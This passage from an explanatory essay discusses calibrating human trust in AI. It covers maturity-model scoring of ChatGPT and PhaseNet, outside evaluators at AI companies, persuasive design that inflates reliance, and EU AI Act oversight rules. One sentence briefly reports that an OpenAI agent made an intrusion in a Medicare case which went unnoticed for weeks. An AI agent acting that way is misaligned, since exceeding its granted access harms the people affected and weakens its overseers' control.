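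None of the 96 papers surveyed by Wischnewski and colleagues reported a field study of how well these methods calibrate trust. The papers reported 61 laboratory studies and 40 online ones. Raees and Papangelis also found little research on how reliance develops over time. The statistical argument for gradually giving systems more autonomy is sound, but there is little evidence of how this affects people's trust over months or years.

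### A maturity model from Sandia and Los Alamos

The company can count the agent's payment errors, but it probably can't inspect the agent's training data or test how well the agent resists attack. It needs someone with more access or expertise for those checks.

Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model*, offer a way to report the results. Most of them work at Sandia and Los Alamos, two US national laboratories. Their model gives a system a score from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

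- Performance characterisation: how well people know the system's performance on the task.
- Bias and robustness quantification: whether anyone has measured its systematic errors and how well it copes with changed conditions.
- Transparency: how well users can understand and predict it.
- Safety and security: how well it is protected against misuse, tampering and leaks.
- Usability: how well its interface, training and documentation serve its users.

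Level 1 means nobody has addressed the dimension in a way that helps users. Level 2 requires basic steps, level 3 systematic analysis and level 4 comprehensive analysis. A system must meet every requirement of a level to receive that score, and the score applies only to a particular task.

Steinmetz and colleagues scored ChatGPT, running the older GPT-4 model, as a tool an analyst would use to answer questions about nuclear science. They also scored a group of PhaseNet models used to detect earthquake waves in data from ground sensors in Italy.

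| Dimension | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | 2: tested on general science questions, but not on nuclear science | 3: tested on Italian data, with an estimate of uncertainty |
| Bias and robustness quantification | 2: some measurements, but none specific to nuclear science | 1: no measurement of robustness |
| Transparency | 1: no access to the model's internal values | 2: experts can experiment with the model |
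| Safety and security | 2: some safeguards, but users can't verify them | 1: no safeguards against misuse |
| Usability | 3: an intuitive interface that users can customise | 1: programming skills required |

The first row shows how much people know about performance, not how good it is. PhaseNet's tests suggest that it finds about 80% of the signals it should, give or take five percentage points. A system that was wrong half the time could score 4 if someone had measured its errors thoroughly enough. This helps people calibrate their trust, because a seismologist who knows that PhaseNet misses about one signal in five can plan for it. But a hurried buyer could mistake a high maturity score for good performance, so the score and the performance results need to appear together, as Steinmetz and colleagues intend.

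The model covers accountability only as part of safety and security, and it has no dimension for reputation. It also doesn't guarantee an independent assessment, since developers can use it to describe their own systems. Steinmetz and colleagues say it has been very useful in conversations about trustworthiness, but they did not test whether seeing the scores makes people's trust in a system more accurate.

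### Ability and assessability

Máté and colleagues divide trustworthiness into ability and assessability. Ability is how dependably a system does what its makers intend, and assessability is how far people can check this and justify their confidence in it. Ability consists of validity, reliability, safety, security and resilience, and assessability consists of transparency, explainability, interpretability and accountability.

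Characteristics such as ability and assessability can be measured. For a robot vacuum cleaner, measures of ability include how much of the floor it covers and how often it gets stuck. Measures of assessability include the accuracy of its map and how well users understand its messages. A manufacturer could also set levels for each characteristic, such as covering more than 80%, 90%, 95% or 98% of the floor.

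The division between real and perceived qualities explains why improving a system may not calibrate trust in it. An owner who is out while her vacuum runs may not be able to tell whether it covered 98% of the floor or 85%, but an accurate map would show her. A vacuum that covers only 60% and shows this on its map is a poor product, but its owner can trust it about as much as it deserves.

Neither part covers whether the intended behaviour is desirable. A vacuum designed to send pictures of the home to advertisers could do so dependably and keep complete records of it. Máté and colleagues add requirements such as privacy or fairness when a situation calls for them. The result depends on who writes the requirements and whether they think of the people a system could harm.

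Máté and colleagues acknowledge that their model still needs testing with real systems and users. They recommend checking that its scores correlate with users' perceived trust, but this test could mislead. If owners trust a poor vacuum because it looks expensive, a correct score should be low even though their trust is high. A better test would compare the scores with later failures, then check whether seeing the scores brings users' trust closer to the vacuum's actual performance.

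### Evaluators inside AI companies

Much of the evidence about a large AI model stays inside the company that built it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

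On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed a broader accord at the White House. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit reports that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

An embedded evaluator could examine records that outsiders never see. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had records of its agent's intrusion for weeks before anyone there noticed it. An evaluator might have found the intrusion sooner, but only with access to those records and time to search them.

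The value of an evaluator's approval depends on how likely the evaluator is to refuse it. Suppose that 70% of models are safe enough to release and that an evaluator approves 95% of those. If the evaluator also approves 10% of unsafe models, the probability that an approved model is safe is:

P(safe | approved) = (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 96%

If the evaluator approves 80% of unsafe models, perhaps for fear of losing the company's business, the probability that an approved model is safe is only 73%. (All these figures are invented.) People would learn little from the approval, although it would look the same to them as a stricter evaluator's.

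People who rely on an evaluator therefore need to know the terms of its work, especially who pays, who can end the arrangement, what the evaluator may inspect, and whether it can publish criticism without the company's permission. A pledge to embed evaluators is weak evidence about a model until the company has settled these terms and the evaluators have reported their findings.

### When designing for trust becomes persuasion

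Designers can also raise trust without giving people any evidence. Lee and See describe research in which people more readily accepted software that seemed to share their personality. Dominant users tended to prefer phrases such as "You should definitely do this", and submissive users phrases such as "Perhaps you should do this".

A designer could use this finding to match the software's wording to each user. People would accept the advice more often, even though it would be no better. The wording would also no longer reliably show how uncertain the advice is, because a dominant doctor might read "definitely" beside an answer with a 57.5% chance of being right.

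Cues like these may be especially effective with complex systems. Liebherr and colleagues report that people who don't understand how an AI system works often rely on emotional trust, a feeling of security, instead of reasoning about its performance. A friendly face or voice can produce this feeling whether or not the system works well.

A relative measure could easily miss the problem. If a warm voice raises trust in the good system from 6 to 7 and in the poor system from 5 to 6, the gap between them is still one point. Counting what people accept is more informative. The table adds invented results for a version of the fracture software with a warm voice.

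| | Without the voice | With the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 75 | 78 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 15 | 19 |
| Under-reliance | 6.25% | 2.5% |
| Over-reliance | 75% | 95% |
| Correct final decisions | 80 | 79 |

With the voice, doctors make one more mistake per 100 patients and miss nearly all of the software's errors. A company that measured only how often doctors accepted the answers might still call the voice a success, because acceptance rose from 90% to 97%.

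Pleasant design can help users without manipulating them. A clear, calm voice, for example, may help a doctor understand a warning she would otherwise ignore. To test a feature, a designer can add it to both the real system and a deliberately worse version. If the feature makes people accept more of the worse version's errors, it is raising their trust without helping them judge the system.

### Whether designers should aim at trust at all

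Raees and Papangelis argue that researchers should measure appropriate reliance directly. They argue that a trust rating doesn't show whether a person can tell good advice from bad, and that people may rate a system highly simply because it agrees with them. On this view, a doctor's feelings about a piece of software matter little if she accepts its right answers and rejects its wrong ones.

This works well for advice that someone can mark as right or wrong. But reliance can't be the only aim, because people also decide whether to use a system at all. A patient who distrusts diagnostic software may refuse a scan, and a count of accepted answers would leave her out.

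Liebherr and colleagues raise a different objection, citing Ryan's argument that users shouldn't carry the whole burden of understanding complex systems. Developers and regulators could instead make trustworthy technology the norm and allow only reliable systems into use. Most people, for example, never work out how far to trust a lift, because they can reasonably assume someone has inspected it.

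The objection is strongest when people have no real choice. A pedestrian can't decide whether a driverless taxi will pass her, so her safety shouldn't depend on how well she judges it. The objection is weaker for the fracture software, which helps the doctor even though it is wrong in one case out of five. Banning it would lower the doctor's accuracy from 80% to 70%, but if she keeps using it, she has to judge each answer.

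Strict approval still requires calibrated trust. The approving body has to judge the system correctly, and Liebherr and colleagues say developers may have to give that body the source code and details of the training data. The public then has to decide how far to trust the body, which is easier than judging every system it approves.

### What Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act require

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it, such as an employer or a school. Articles 13 and 14 cover high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants or grades exams.

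Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk AI systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use them appropriately. The instructions must include the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, any known circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. A provider whose grading software was less accurate for students writing in a second language might therefore have to tell the school, though Article 13 doesn't require it to tell the students.

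Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
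- interrupt it safely, for example with a stop button.

*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. Knowing about this bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. A teacher who understands it could still accept 15 of the grading software's 20 mistakes. The Act sets no maximum rate of over-reliance, so a provider that wanted to know whether its oversight measures worked would have to test them with teachers on cases where the software was wrong.

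Both articles were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and grading, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys.

Driverless cars come under separate EU rules on vehicle approval, so Articles 13 and 14 don't apply to them directly. But the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts new rules on AI safety components in vehicles.
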